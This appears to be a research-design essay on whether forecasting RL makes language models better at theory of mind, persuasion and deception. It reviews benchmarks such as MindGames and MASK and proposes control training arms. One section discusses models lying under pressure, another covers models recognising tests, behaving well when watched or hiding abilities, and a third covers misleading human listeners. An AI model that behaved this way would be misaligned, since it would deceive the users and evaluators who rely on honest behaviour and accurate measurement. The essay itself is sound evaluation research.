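Studies of people can measure intelligence alongside forecasting and theory of mind. In the best-known one, *Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”* (Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts, 2010), people who were better at predicting price changes in a market with insiders (traders with private information) also scored higher on two tests of theory of mind.

The *Internet Appendix for ‘Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”’* describes the tasks. Participants watched replays of a market in which students had traded for real money. The replay stopped every ten seconds, and they predicted whether the price would be higher, lower or the same ten seconds later. In one theory-of-mind test, they watched a film of moving geometric shapes, which viewers tend to see as chasing or avoiding each other, and predicted whether the large triangle would move towards the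 small one or away from it. In the other, they saw 36 pictures of people's eyes and chose the word that best described what each person was thinking or feeling. They also tried to solve seven logic riddles.

*Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 43 people took part and that scores on the riddles did not significantly predict success. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant, so a small study that finds a significant correlation will often exaggerate it.

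Another problem with the test with shapes is that it is itself a forecasting test. The market replay showed offers to buy and sell as coloured circles that moved, grew and shrank. Someone good at spotting patterns in movement could do well at both the test and the replay without understanding anyone's intentions. The test with eyes involves no prediction, so its correlation with forecasting is better evidence about mind-reading.

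Corgnet and colleagues did not find that correlation in a larger study of 125 people. Their study was not an exact replication, because participants estimated an asset's true value instead of its next price change. The asset could be worth 50, 240 or 490. For each of 60 markets, participants watched a replay of the trading, gave each possible value a probability, and earned money under a proper scoring rule similar to the Brier score.

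Scores on the eyes test had almost no relationship with accuracy. Of the 12 effects the researchers estimated for it, one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Scores on the two theory-of-mind tests were not significantly correlated with each other.

The shapes test predicted accuracy only slightly. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an average error 2.5 points lower (p = 0.032). For comparison, the error was 138 points higher in markets where prices were far from the asset's true value than in other markets.

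The direction of the effect also depended on the market. When prices were close to the true value and participants saw a full animated display, a better shapes score was associated with an error 5.6 points lower (p = 0.042). When prices were badly wrong, it was associated with an error 6.5 points higher (p = 0.064). Corgnet and colleagues had predicted this reversal, reasoning that people who readily see intentions will also see them in noise. Neither result is significant at the usual 0.05 level after correcting for four hypothesis tests, though both come close.

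General intelligence probably doesn't explain the link in this sample, because scores on the shapes test barely correlated with scores on a test of abstract reasoning (−0.04). That differs from the pattern expected across language models, although people recruited through a university may vary too little in intelligence for the correlation to show.

Intelligence seems to matter among the best forecasters of world events. Corgnet and colleagues cite Tetlock and Gardner's finding that these superforecasters have high IQs. If superforecasters are also unusually good at understanding people, their intelligence could explain both skills.

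The study measured manipulativeness by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as that they would pretend to like someone to get favours. In markets with badly wrong prices, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had an average error 5.1 points lower (p = 0.011). The researchers attribute this to manipulative people expecting manipulation from others and so being slower to trust a price. In markets with accurate prices, more manipulative people did slightly worse, if anything, and across all markets the effect was not significant. The questionnaire measured how inclined people were to manipulate others, not how well they could do it.

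Participants learned the right answer after each of the 60 markets, but their forecasts did not improve with practice. The study therefore could not have shown whether getting better at forecasting makes people better at reading minds, even if participants had taken the theory-of-mind tests both before and after the markets.

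## Choosing tests of theory of mind, persuasion and deception

A model's scores on most common tests of theory of mind, persuasion and deception can rise after forecasting RL even if the model has learned nothing about people, so an experiment that compares scores before and after training depends heavily on which tests it uses.

How closely each test resembles forecasting also matters. A near-transfer test has similar content to the training and requires a similar kind of answer, while a far-transfer test differs in both. For example, stating the probability that a stranger enjoyed a conversation is similar to forecasting, but persuading that stranger to give money to charity is much less similar.

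### Questions about stories

Most theory-of-mind tests for language models, including Hi-ToM, FANToM and OpenToM, consist of questions about short stories or conversations. These tests cost very little to run, and a program can mark the answers.

The best-known weakness of theory of mind tests is that some can be solved with shortcuts. On the four data sets that failed the audit by Zhong and colleagues, including Hi-ToM and FANToM, simple rules beat GPT-4o by more than 10 percentage points. Questions that only require tracking who saw what were the most vulnerable, and questions about intentions were much less so. Zhong and colleagues consider the flawed sets harmful for training but acceptable for evaluation, which seems right for a model that hasn't been trained to exploit shortcuts. But forecasting RL rewards a model for using any regularity that predicts an outcome, so the trained copy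 might find a shortcut that the starting model missed. OpenToM and ToMATO, which passed the audit, are safer choices.

Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's pretraining data, is less of a problem here than usual. Nguyen lists it among the main faults of theory-of-mind benchmarks, but a before-and-after experiment compares two copies of a model pretrained on the same text, so memorised answers should raise both scores by about the same amount. The remaining risk is that they raise the starting model's score too high to leave room for a gain. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the published training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and ruled out that it contained their 192 belief stories.

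Their study also shows how forecasting RL could appear to improve theory of mind without doing so. Further training on reasoning made models even more likely to treat a character who "thinks" something as mistaken, and forecasting RL could do the same. In an invented example, accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent on false-belief stories but falls from 70 to 60 per cent on true-belief stories. Testing only false-belief stories would show a gain of 10 points, although the model had only become more likely to treat "thinks" as a sign of error. The 192 stories include true beliefs to guard against this, and half of the questions replace "thinks" with an action, such as where the character goes to get the object.

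Even a perfect story test would measure only how well the model predicts people as an onlooker. To influence someone, the model also has to find out what that person knows and wants, and then decide what to say.

### MindGames

Moore and colleagues built a game called MindGames to test this. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, so there are nine facts in all. In a scenario about AI policy, the three things are safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine facts and wants the target to choose, say, proposal A. The target doesn't know four of the facts and initially prefers C. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose A, but learning all four would lead it to choose B, so the persuader has to disclose some facts and withhold others.

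For example, suppose the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader can win by saying that A speeds up development and that C makes AI less safe. If the persuader adds that B speeds up development and increases public trust, the target chooses B.

In the revealed condition, the persuader sees a list of what the target knows and values, while in the hidden condition it has to ask the target or infer these things.

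Moore and colleagues ran three experiments with different targets. In the first, the target was a program they called a rational bot. GPT-4o classified each message by whether it disclosed a fact or asked about the bot's information or values, and the bot gave a standard reply. It answered questions truthfully, offered no other information, and always chose the proposal that was best for it given the facts it had, so rhetoric had no effect. In the second, people played the target with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well by them. In the third, people acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

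The table shows how often human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 won.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden (%) | Revealed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29 | 22 |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6 | 65 |
| People with assigned values | People | 34 | 35 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51 | 66 |
| People with their own values | People | 37 | 54 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43 | 94 |

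When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. If a persuader disclosed n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its probability of winning would be

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the probability of then including both helpful ones. Their product peaks at 7.5 per cent, when six facts are disclosed. o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game, so its 6 per cent is about what random choices would produce. Human persuaders asked more questions than o3 (6.1 per game, compared with 4.7) and disclosed fewer facts (2.5). Moore, Overmark and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, had found the same contrast between people and an earlier model, o1.

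o3 did much better against human targets. It won more often than human persuaders in both conditions, although its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed one. It asked very few questions, just 0.4 per game in the hidden condition of the second experiment. Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In those hidden games, o3 persuaded 51 per cent of the people but would have persuaded the bot only 2 per cent of the time. People often volunteered what they wanted. Some may have switched to the persuader's proposal when it was just as good for them, and others may have responded to rhetoric.

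An experimenter therefore needs separate tests for persuasion and planning theory of mind, but the results with people are fairly noisy. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third because the target's initial choice didn't fit the target's values, and o3's 94 per cent comes from only 18 games. They also acknowledge that o3's failure with the bot could reflect weak multi-step planning or trouble with an uncooperative partner, not only a poor causal understanding of minds. o3 dates from April 2025, so a newer model might start with a higher score.

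### Why forecasting might improve only associative theory of mind

Associative theory of mind is often sufficient in the revealed condition, because the persuader can match the listed preferences to the available facts. The hidden condition requires planning theory of mind, because the persuader has to notice what it doesn't know about the target, ask about it, and work out how each possible disclosure would change the target's choice.

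A forecasting model is in much the same position as a persuader in the revealed condition. It usually gets background and news articles with the question, and has to judge what people in that situation usually do. It doesn't question the people involved or decide which facts to keep from them. Forecasting RL should therefore improve results in the revealed condition more than in the hidden one, if it improves either.

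Training with a search tool, as in *ALPHABET*, may be a partial exception. It rewards a model for noticing what information it lacks and looking for it before answering, which a persuader must also do in the hidden condition. But a search engine has no preferences, and querying it doesn't involve changing anyone's mind, so the model would practice finding information but not persuading.

MindGames is also fairly resistant to false gains. A model that only became more or less talkative could not score above 7.5 per cent by disclosing facts at random. It could improve by learning to open every game with "What do you know, and what do you want?", since the bot always answers, but that would be a useful habit and only a small gain in understanding. To check for this, the experimenter can compare the two copies only on games in which both asked those questions. If the trained copy still wins more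 often, it is making better use of the answers.

### Predicting how sure someone is

One theory-of-mind test is itself a forecasting task. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2025), a model reads a conversation and estimates how certain one speaker is about something, such as whether they like the other person. The conversations are negotiations over camping supplies, video calls between strangers, and exchanges with a booking service. In the first two, the speakers rated their own satisfaction or how much they liked each other, and the researchers converted these ratings into probabilities.

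Some versions are harder. A model may have to estimate how certain Anna is that Ben likes her, which is a belief about someone else's feelings. It may also have to estimate what Sicilia and Alikhani call false uncertainty,

P − p,

where P is the probability Anna gives and p is the true probability. If she is 80 per cent sure that Ben likes her and the true probability is 50 per cent, her false uncertainty is 0.3. This is a graded version of the false-belief test, in which someone can be partly wrong.

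Eight language models explained at most 7 per cent of the variance in people's uncertainty on these tasks (a correlation of about 0.26), which leaves plenty of room for improvement. In one example, a speaker was 27 per cent certain of liking the other person more than chance would predict, and Llama 3.1 70B estimated that certainty at 90 per cent.

This is a good near-transfer test because the model reads text and states a probability, as in forecasting RL. But better calibration alone could raise the score. If the trained copy lowered its estimate for that speaker from 90 to 60 per cent, its error would fall from 63 to 33 points, even if it had lowered all its estimates in the same way. The experimenter should therefore rescale both copies' estimates with the same kind of formula, fitted on separate conversations, and check whether the trained copy is better at telling confident speakers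 from doubtful ones. Correlation is a useful measure here because it doesn't change when every estimate shrinks towards the middle by the same proportion.

Sicilia and Alikhani warn that real conversations may contain surface cues that let a model guess well without inferring anyone's mental state. A gain on this task would therefore be at most evidence of better associative theory of mind.

### Measuring persuasion

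The cheapest persuasion test uses a simulated listener, but relying on one is risky. In MindGames, o3 won 6 per cent of hidden games against a bot playing the listener and 51 per cent against people. A language model would respond more naturally than the bot, but arguments that sway a language model may not sway people. Simulated listeners are useful for checking many copies of a model during training, but the final comparison needs human listeners.

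Asking people to rate arguments is not enough to test persuasion either. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate, and the model won 51.2 per cent of the time. These ratings measure who the raters thought argued better, but raters may admire a speech without changing their minds.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured changes in attitude directly. Listeners in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Compared with this control, randomly recruited members of the public shifted listeners' attitudes by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI models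 by about 13.

A forecasting experiment can use the same design, with the starting model and its trained copy as the persuaders. This removes the largest expense, the canvassers' pay of £140 an hour. Listeners earned about £12 an hour and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 1,000 conversations would cost roughly £2,800 in listeners' pay, excluding survey time and fees.

Message length is the most likely source of a misleading result. The AI models wrote 294 words per message on average, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write shorter messages at human speed, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across 13 groups of persuaders this number explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Forecasting RL could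 easily make a model write shorter messages or, if it trains with a search tool, cite more facts. Either change could alter the persuasion score by itself.

The experimenter should therefore compare the copies twice, once at whatever length each prefers and once at matched lengths. The free comparison shows what users would experience, and the matched one shows whether the model uses its words better. Models don't follow length instructions exactly, so Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted the requested length each day. If E is the intended average, M the average so far and s the share of the data already collected, the next request is

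(E − sM) / (1 − s).

The intended average is 51 words and the first 40 per cent of the conversations averaged 60, so the model should now aim for an average of (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words in the rest.

Even when length is matched, a gain could come from a better model of individuals or of crowds. To tell which, the experimenter can give the model a short profile of the listener in half of the conversations, as in the revealed condition of MindGames, and see whether the profile increases the trained copy's advantage.

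Attitudes are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), from some of the same researchers, reports that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. But effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour, and providing information about the issue worked relatively well only for changing attitudes. A model could therefore get better at changing either attitudes or behaviour without getting better at changing the other.

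Donations are a fairly cheap way to test behaviour. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The stakes were low. The effect was also no longer detectable when the researchers offered the same people another bonus about four and a half months later. Effects on attitudes faded too, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A follow-up survey would show whether a gain from training lasts, but the remaining effects are so small that it would probably miss a small gain.

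A persuasion study can also include a forecasting test with little extra work. After each conversation, a fresh copy of the model reads the listener's first rating and the transcript, then predicts the final rating. This would show whether forecasting RL improves the model's ability to predict people's reactions, even if it doesn't make the model more persuasive.

### Measuring deception

Deception needs two tests, one measuring how often the model lies when it is free to choose and one measuring how well it misleads when told to.

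MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a well-known test of whether a model lies when given a reason to. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020. They first gave the model a reason to lie about the fact, for instance while writing a press statement. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believed. A separate language model extracted the claims from the tested model's answers. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief.

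They scored accuracy separately by comparing the model's belief with the truth. The actual rate was 11.4 per cent. A model that says 9 per cent under pressure is inaccurate but honest if it believes that figure, and accurate but lying if it believes the rate was 11.4. Many earlier tests of truthfulness mark the answer wrong in both cases, so forecasting RL could seem to make a model more honest just by improving its knowledge.

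Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60). The share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2.

A model can raise its honesty score on MASK by giving more evasive answers, because Ren and colleagues define the score as the share of examples without a lie and don't count evasions as lies. This matters particularly for forecasting RL, since a model trained to state probabilities may hedge more. Suppose a model gives 40 honest answers, 40 lies and 20 evasions out of 100, for an honesty score of 60. After training it gives 30 honest answers, 30 lies and 40 evasions, so its score rises to 70 even though half of its definite claims are still lies. An experimenter should report all three counts, along with the share of definite claims that are lies.

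The benchmark also mixes several kinds of pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six, including pressure to defend an earlier falsehood, to invent statistics, and to write disinformation on request. Requests for disinformation partly test obedience, so a copy that had become worse at following instructions could look more honest. Separate results for each kind of pressure would show whether this had happened.

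The labels are debatable too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that MASK undercounts deception, because a model may lie about something other than the one statement being scored. It still considers MASK reasonable for comparing models' overall honesty, since the same bias affects all of them. Such a comparison would also work for two copies of one model, unless training changed the kind of lie it tends to tell. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automated detector of deception and other failures, finds that many disagreements involve the model continuing a user's draft. If the draft falsely claims that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter and the model continues it, it is unclear whether the model has lied.

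Newer tests cover more kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes Liar's Bench, which has six scenarios and includes misleading omissions and evasion through irrelevant truths. It is mainly meant for testing lie detectors, so an experimenter would have to adapt it. Another option is DeceptionBench, the name of two benchmarks from different groups. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used one of them to measure dishonesty after fine-tuning, but one fine-tuned model had trouble following the required answer format, and answers that didn't follow it were excluded. Forecasting RL could cause the same problem. If the trained copy fails to follow the format mostly on difficult questions, excluding those answers would make the two copies' scores incomparable.

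None of these scores can replace a test of ability. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found no significant correlation between 12 models' honesty scores on MASK and how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, where the impostor has to avoid suspicion. GPT-5 scored high on honesty but was about average as an impostor. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but an honest model is clearly not always bad at lying.

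The experimenter could measure ability by adapting the persuasion study. The model would try to convince listeners of the wrong answer to a factual question in some conversations and the right answer in others. Before and after each conversation, the listeners would state how likely they thought each answer was. The shift towards wrong answers measures the ability to mislead, and the difference between that shift and the shift towards right answers measures Finnveden's asymmetric persuasion. The experimenter should tell the listeners the right answers at the end.

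A test of deception shouldn't rely on listeners noticing lies unaided. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If listeners already miss nearly all of the starting model's falsehoods, a model that lies more skillfully can score only slightly better. Warning listeners that their partner may be lying, or letting them look things up, would make the test more sensitive.

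### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts with names such as "ABC Company" or "Alice, Charlie, and Bob", because a model might take these as signs of a test in which its answers would deceive nobody. Measures of the tendency to lie are especially vulnerable, since a model can choose to behave well while it thinks someone is watching. Ability scores can also be distorted, because a model may hide what it can do, and Nguyen raises the possibility of a model that deliberately conceals its theory of mind from evaluators.

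Forecasting RL could make the model more likely to recognise tests, because it trains on thousands of questions that look like an exam. If the trained model recognises tests more often than the starting model does, its honesty score could rise even if it treats ordinary users no differently. One check is to write a realistic version and an obviously artificial version of each scenario, and see whether the gap in honesty scores between them grows after training. Another is to ask both models afterwards whether the scenario was a test, though their answers may be unreliable.

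### A battery from near to far transfer

The table lists a recommended set of tests in rough order of distance from forecasting.

| Test | What it measures | What could fake a gain | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New forecasting questions | Whether the training worked | Leaked outcomes | Use only events after the last training question resolved |
| Certainty of speakers in a conversation | Reading one person's state of mind | Better calibration | Rescale both copies' estimates and compare correlations |
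| OpenToM, ToMATO and the 192 belief stories | Predicting people as an onlooker | Shortcuts; bias from "thinks" | Report true and false beliefs separately |
| MindGames with the bot, revealed | Using known beliefs and values to choose what to say | Better general reasoning | Compare with a copy trained on mathematics |
| MindGames with the bot, hidden | Planning theory of mind | A habit of asking standard questions | Compare games in which both copies asked them |
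| MASK | Tendency to lie under pressure | Hedging; recognising the test | Count evasions; vary how realistic the prompts are |
| Attitude change in people | Persuasion | Longer messages with more facts | Repeat at matched lengths |
| Donations | Influence on behaviour | Longer messages with more facts | Repeat at matched lengths |
| Convincing people of false answers | Ability to mislead | Better persuasion in general | Compare with true answers |

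The first six tests need no new human participants, so an experimenter can run them on every copy and at several points during training. The last three are worth running only on the finished copies, but they are worth running there even if theory-of-mind scores stay flat. With a small budget, the most informative tests are speaker certainty, which measures how well a model predicts people; the hidden condition of MindGames, which measures how well it plans to influence them; and attitude change, which measures how much it influences them.

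## Training arms and controls

A model that does better on theory-of-mind tests after forecasting RL may have improved for reasons unrelated to forecasting. The training also exposed it to thousands of news articles, gave it practice in long reasoning and taught it a strict answer format. To find the cause, an experimenter trains copies of the same starting model differently and gives them all the same tests. Each copy is a training arm, and each control arm tests another explanation for the improvement.

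| Training arm | What the copy trains on | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | Nothing | The score would have been as high without training |
| Forecasting RL | Resolved questions with their true outcomes | – |
| Shuffled outcomes | The same questions, with outcomes swapped between similar ones | Practice with the format, base rates and cautious probabilities caused the gain |
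| Mathematics RL | Problems with checkable answers | Better general reasoning caused the gain |
| Articles only | Predicting the next word of the same news articles | Reading about people caused the gain |
| Theory of mind | Questions about characters' beliefs, intentions and feelings | The tests can't detect a gain |

### What each control can show

Specific transfer is measured separately against each control. In the earlier example, the untouched model scored 60 on a theory-of-mind test, the forecasting copy 66 and the mathematics copy 64. If a copy trained on shuffled outcomes scored 62, specific transfer would be 2 points relative to mathematics and 4 relative to shuffled outcomes. It would be a mistake to subtract both controls' gains from the forecasting copy's 6-point gain, which would leave zero. Both control copies practised long reasoning, so any gain from that practice would be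 subtracted twice.

The original model, without RL training, needs to be evaluated fairly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who also helped create OpenForecaster, compared the scores in several RL papers with official or standardised ones and found discrepancies. They argue that a model whose reasoning RL has improved should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

The mathematics copy can also control for calibration if it gives a probability with every answer and is trained with the same reward as the forecasting copy. Chandak and colleagues note that Damani and colleagues had already used the Brier part of OpenForecaster's reward, without the added point for a correct answer, on short questions in other fields. The puzzle generators in *Reasoning Gym* have adjustable difficulty, so the experimenter can choose problems that the starting model solves about as often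 as it answers forecasting questions correctly. However, training on mathematics can itself improve other skills. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on algebra, its accuracy rose from 29.6 to 46.1 per cent in arithmetic and from 13.5 to 20.7 per cent on algorithmic puzzles.

The articles-only copy is a demanding control because it learns to predict the articles' text, and so probably absorbs more of what they report than a copy trained by forecasting RL, which adjusts only the model's own answers. Training a chatbot on raw news can also make it worse at conversation, so the experimenter should mix in some ordinary conversations. The model would learn little from reinforcement learning on reading comprehension, though that might seem a closer match to forecasting RL. Qwen3-32B already answers 95 per cent of the questions in OpenForesight correctly when given the source article,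 and training has no differences to reinforce when every attempt at a question is correct.

The theory-of-mind copy is a positive control, so its scores should rise if the tests work. Zhong and colleagues' model improved by about 22 points on ToMATO after training on it, and a test that missed a gain that large would be useless. A test that detects a 22-point gain could still miss a 3-point one, so the experimenter should train several copies on different amounts of ToMATO, from a few dozen questions upwards, to find the smallest gain the tests can detect.

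A persuasion test needs its own positive control, which can be run without any training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models lost much of their advantage when they had to write short messages at human speed. The same model should therefore persuade better when it writes freely than when it keeps to about 50 words per message. A test that can't detect this difference is unlikely to detect the effect of forecasting RL.

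### Why shuffled outcomes still change a model

To build the shuffled arm, the experimenter groups similar yes-or-no questions with similar base rates, such as questions about whether a minister will resign within three months. A program then shuffles the outcomes within each group. The share of "yes" answers stays the same, but the outcomes no longer depend on the evidence about each case.

Suppose a group has 100 questions, of which 20 resolved "yes". A good forecaster can use the evidence to give one set of 20 questions a probability of 0.6 and the other 80 a probability of 0.1, and both probabilities are accurate. The table compares this forecaster's expected Brier score (lower is better) with the score from ignoring the evidence and always answering 0.2.

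| Forecaster | True outcomes | Shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the evidence | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Always answers 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Using the evidence improves the score by 0.04 when the outcomes are true and worsens it by 0.04 when they are shuffled. The copy trained on shuffled outcomes therefore learns to state base rates and ignore the evidence, perhaps by reading less carefully or cutting its reasoning short. This could make it do worse on other tests, so a gap between the two copies might reflect damage to the shuffled copy rather than a gain from forecasting.

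Shuffling works even less well on open-ended questions. If "Tadej Pogačar" becomes the answer to the question about Ukraine's prime minister, every sensible guess is wrong, and the copy does best by giving its answers a probability of zero. The experimenter should restrict this arm to yes-or-no questions and compare it with a forecasting copy trained on the same questions. The experimenter should also reshuffle the outcomes each time a question repeats, because OpenForecaster's training went through its questions five times, which might be enough to memorise a fixed set of false outcomes.

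Rewarding answers at random, an obvious alternative control, can still change a model a great deal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and rewarded each answer with a probability of one half, whether or not it was right. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test set rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

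The model seems to have made more use of a habit it already had, writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did this in 65 per cent of them, although it couldn't run the code, and these solutions were right more often than the rest. After training with uninformative rewards, it did so in more than 90 per cent. Just starting its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked such a useful habit, mostly stayed level or got worse with these rewards.

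Researchers still dispute why random rewards would strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards should raise and lower probabilities equally on average, but clipping would shift the result towards words that are already likely. OpenForecaster's training also used clipping, with an upper limit of 28 per cent.

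Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) reject this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of words, and accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off. They also saw gains in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They propose that strong models benefit more because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards misdirect less of the training. This seems to explain why strong models lose little accuracy better than it explains why they gain any.

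Other researchers suspect that the gains come from memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to test problems the models had seen in pretraining, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Oertell and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, doubt that the gains are real. In their experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

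Memorisation could also distort the results of social tests. A before-and-after comparison assumes that memorised test questions help both copies equally. If RL makes a model more likely to recall them, the trained copy would gain on old theory-of-mind questions without understanding people any better. Newly written stories avoid this problem, and a gain on the old stories by a shuffled or coin-flip copy would reveal it.

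Models like Qwen3-8B may be less affected, since Shao and colleagues report that models with earlier RL training barely improved with nearly any reward. Chen and colleagues' results with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, are a reason not to rely on this. The shuffled arm is still worth running, as long as the experimenter compares it with the untouched model instead of assuming that shuffled training had no effect.

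### Splitting the questions by content

The most informative comparison is between three copies of the model trained on different kinds of forecasting questions. One trains on decisions by named people, one on the behaviour of crowds, and one on physical events such as storms. All three read news and state probabilities, with the same format and reward. They differ in what determines the outcomes, so a difference in their persuasion or theory-of-mind scores would be hard to attribute to anything else.

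If training transfers through the individual route, the named-people copy should improve most on theory of mind. If it transfers through the crowd route, the crowd copy should improve most at persuading strangers. Equal gains would suggest better general reasoning. The physical-events copy is a better control than the mathematics copy because it learns to forecast without learning much about people.

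Existing labels aren't suitable for this split. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, used a language model to sort prediction-market questions into six topics, including politics, finance and sport. A topic doesn't show what decides the outcome, since politics includes both cabinet appointments and elections. The first word of a question doesn't show this either. OpenForecaster's accuracy on "who" questions rose from 27.8 to 33.9 per cent, but these include who will wear the yellow jersey in a cycling race.

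Human raters should label the questions instead. They see the question and its background but not the outcome, the model's forecasts or the purpose of the experiment. For each question, they decide whether a forecaster would most need to know what a particular person or small group will decide, how a large number of people will behave, or how a physical process will unfold.

The first question, from Karkar and Chopra's set, is whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150 per cent by the end of June 2025. The president decides this, and market reactions and Chinese retaliation matter through their effect on him. The question is therefore about a named person, although a topic label might put it under finance.

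The second question, from Chandak and colleagues, is who would be the Democratic nominee for mayor of New York City. The answer is a person's name, Zohran Mamdani, so a program that sorted questions by type of answer would group it with the first. Mamdani could have changed the outcome by withdrawing, but nobody seriously expected him to. A forecaster most needed to know how primary voters would behave, so the question belongs with those about crowds.

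The third question is which Australian state besides New South Wales a "second surge" of rain and wind would affect. The weather is a physical process, but the question resolves according to warnings written by people at the Bureau of Meteorology, so a careful rater could hesitate over it. The experimenter can discard the question or rewrite it to resolve on rainfall at particular weather stations. With three raters per question, a sensible rule is to keep only questions on which all three agree.

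The sets also need to be similarly difficult. Without news articles, GPT-5 answered 84 per cent of Karkar and Chopra's geopolitics questions correctly and 52 per cent of their sport questions. Adding articles raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40 to 68 per cent and lowered DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment from 68 to 40 per cent. These figures are rough because each topic had only 25 questions, but the experimenter should still measure difficulty with the same articles that the copies will get in training.

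To match the sets, the experimenter sorts all the questions into cells by length and by the starting model's score, then draws the same number from each set within each cell. If a cell has 900 questions about named people, 400 about crowds and 150 about physical events, the experimenter draws 150 of each. This discards many questions, and those about physical events will probably be the scarcest. The *Forecast-Dojo* environment from Ye and colleagues has 1,338 training events, too few for a three-way split with matching. Generating more questions from news about storms, earthquakes and wildfires is affordable, since Chandak and colleagues spent about $2,200 to create their 52,183 training questions.

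Two question sets that are equally hard for the starting model may still differ in how much it can learn from them. The model may score 0.25 on one set because the outcomes are close to coin flips, and 0.25 on the other because it reasons badly about them. Training can only improve the second score. If the named-people copy improves its forecasts by 0.05 and the physical-events copy by 0.01, a difference in their theory-of-mind scores could mean only that one copy learned more. The experimenter should therefore also compare the copies at points in training where their forecasts have improved equally, each measured on new questions of its own kind.

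### Matching the amount of training

The mathematics and forecasting copies also need comparable amounts of training. The easiest measure to equalise is the number of updates to the weights. But if solutions to mathematics problems are twice as long as forecasts, equal updates give the mathematics copy twice as much practice at writing out its reasoning. Equalising the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) that each copy writes would instead make the number of updates differ. Choosing problems that produce answers of similar length largely avoids this conflict.

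Two copies with equal updates can still end up at different distances from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = E[log P(y) − log P₀(y)],

where P₀(y) and P(y) are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained copy give to an answer y, and E is the average over answers that the trained copy writes. Suppose the starting model says "yes" half the time and the trained copy 80 per cent of the time, with "no" as the only alternative. Using natural logarithms, D is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The experimenter should measure D on ordinary requests, such as writing a letter. A copy that has moved far from the starting model there may have become a worse conversationalist for reasons unrelated to what it trained on.

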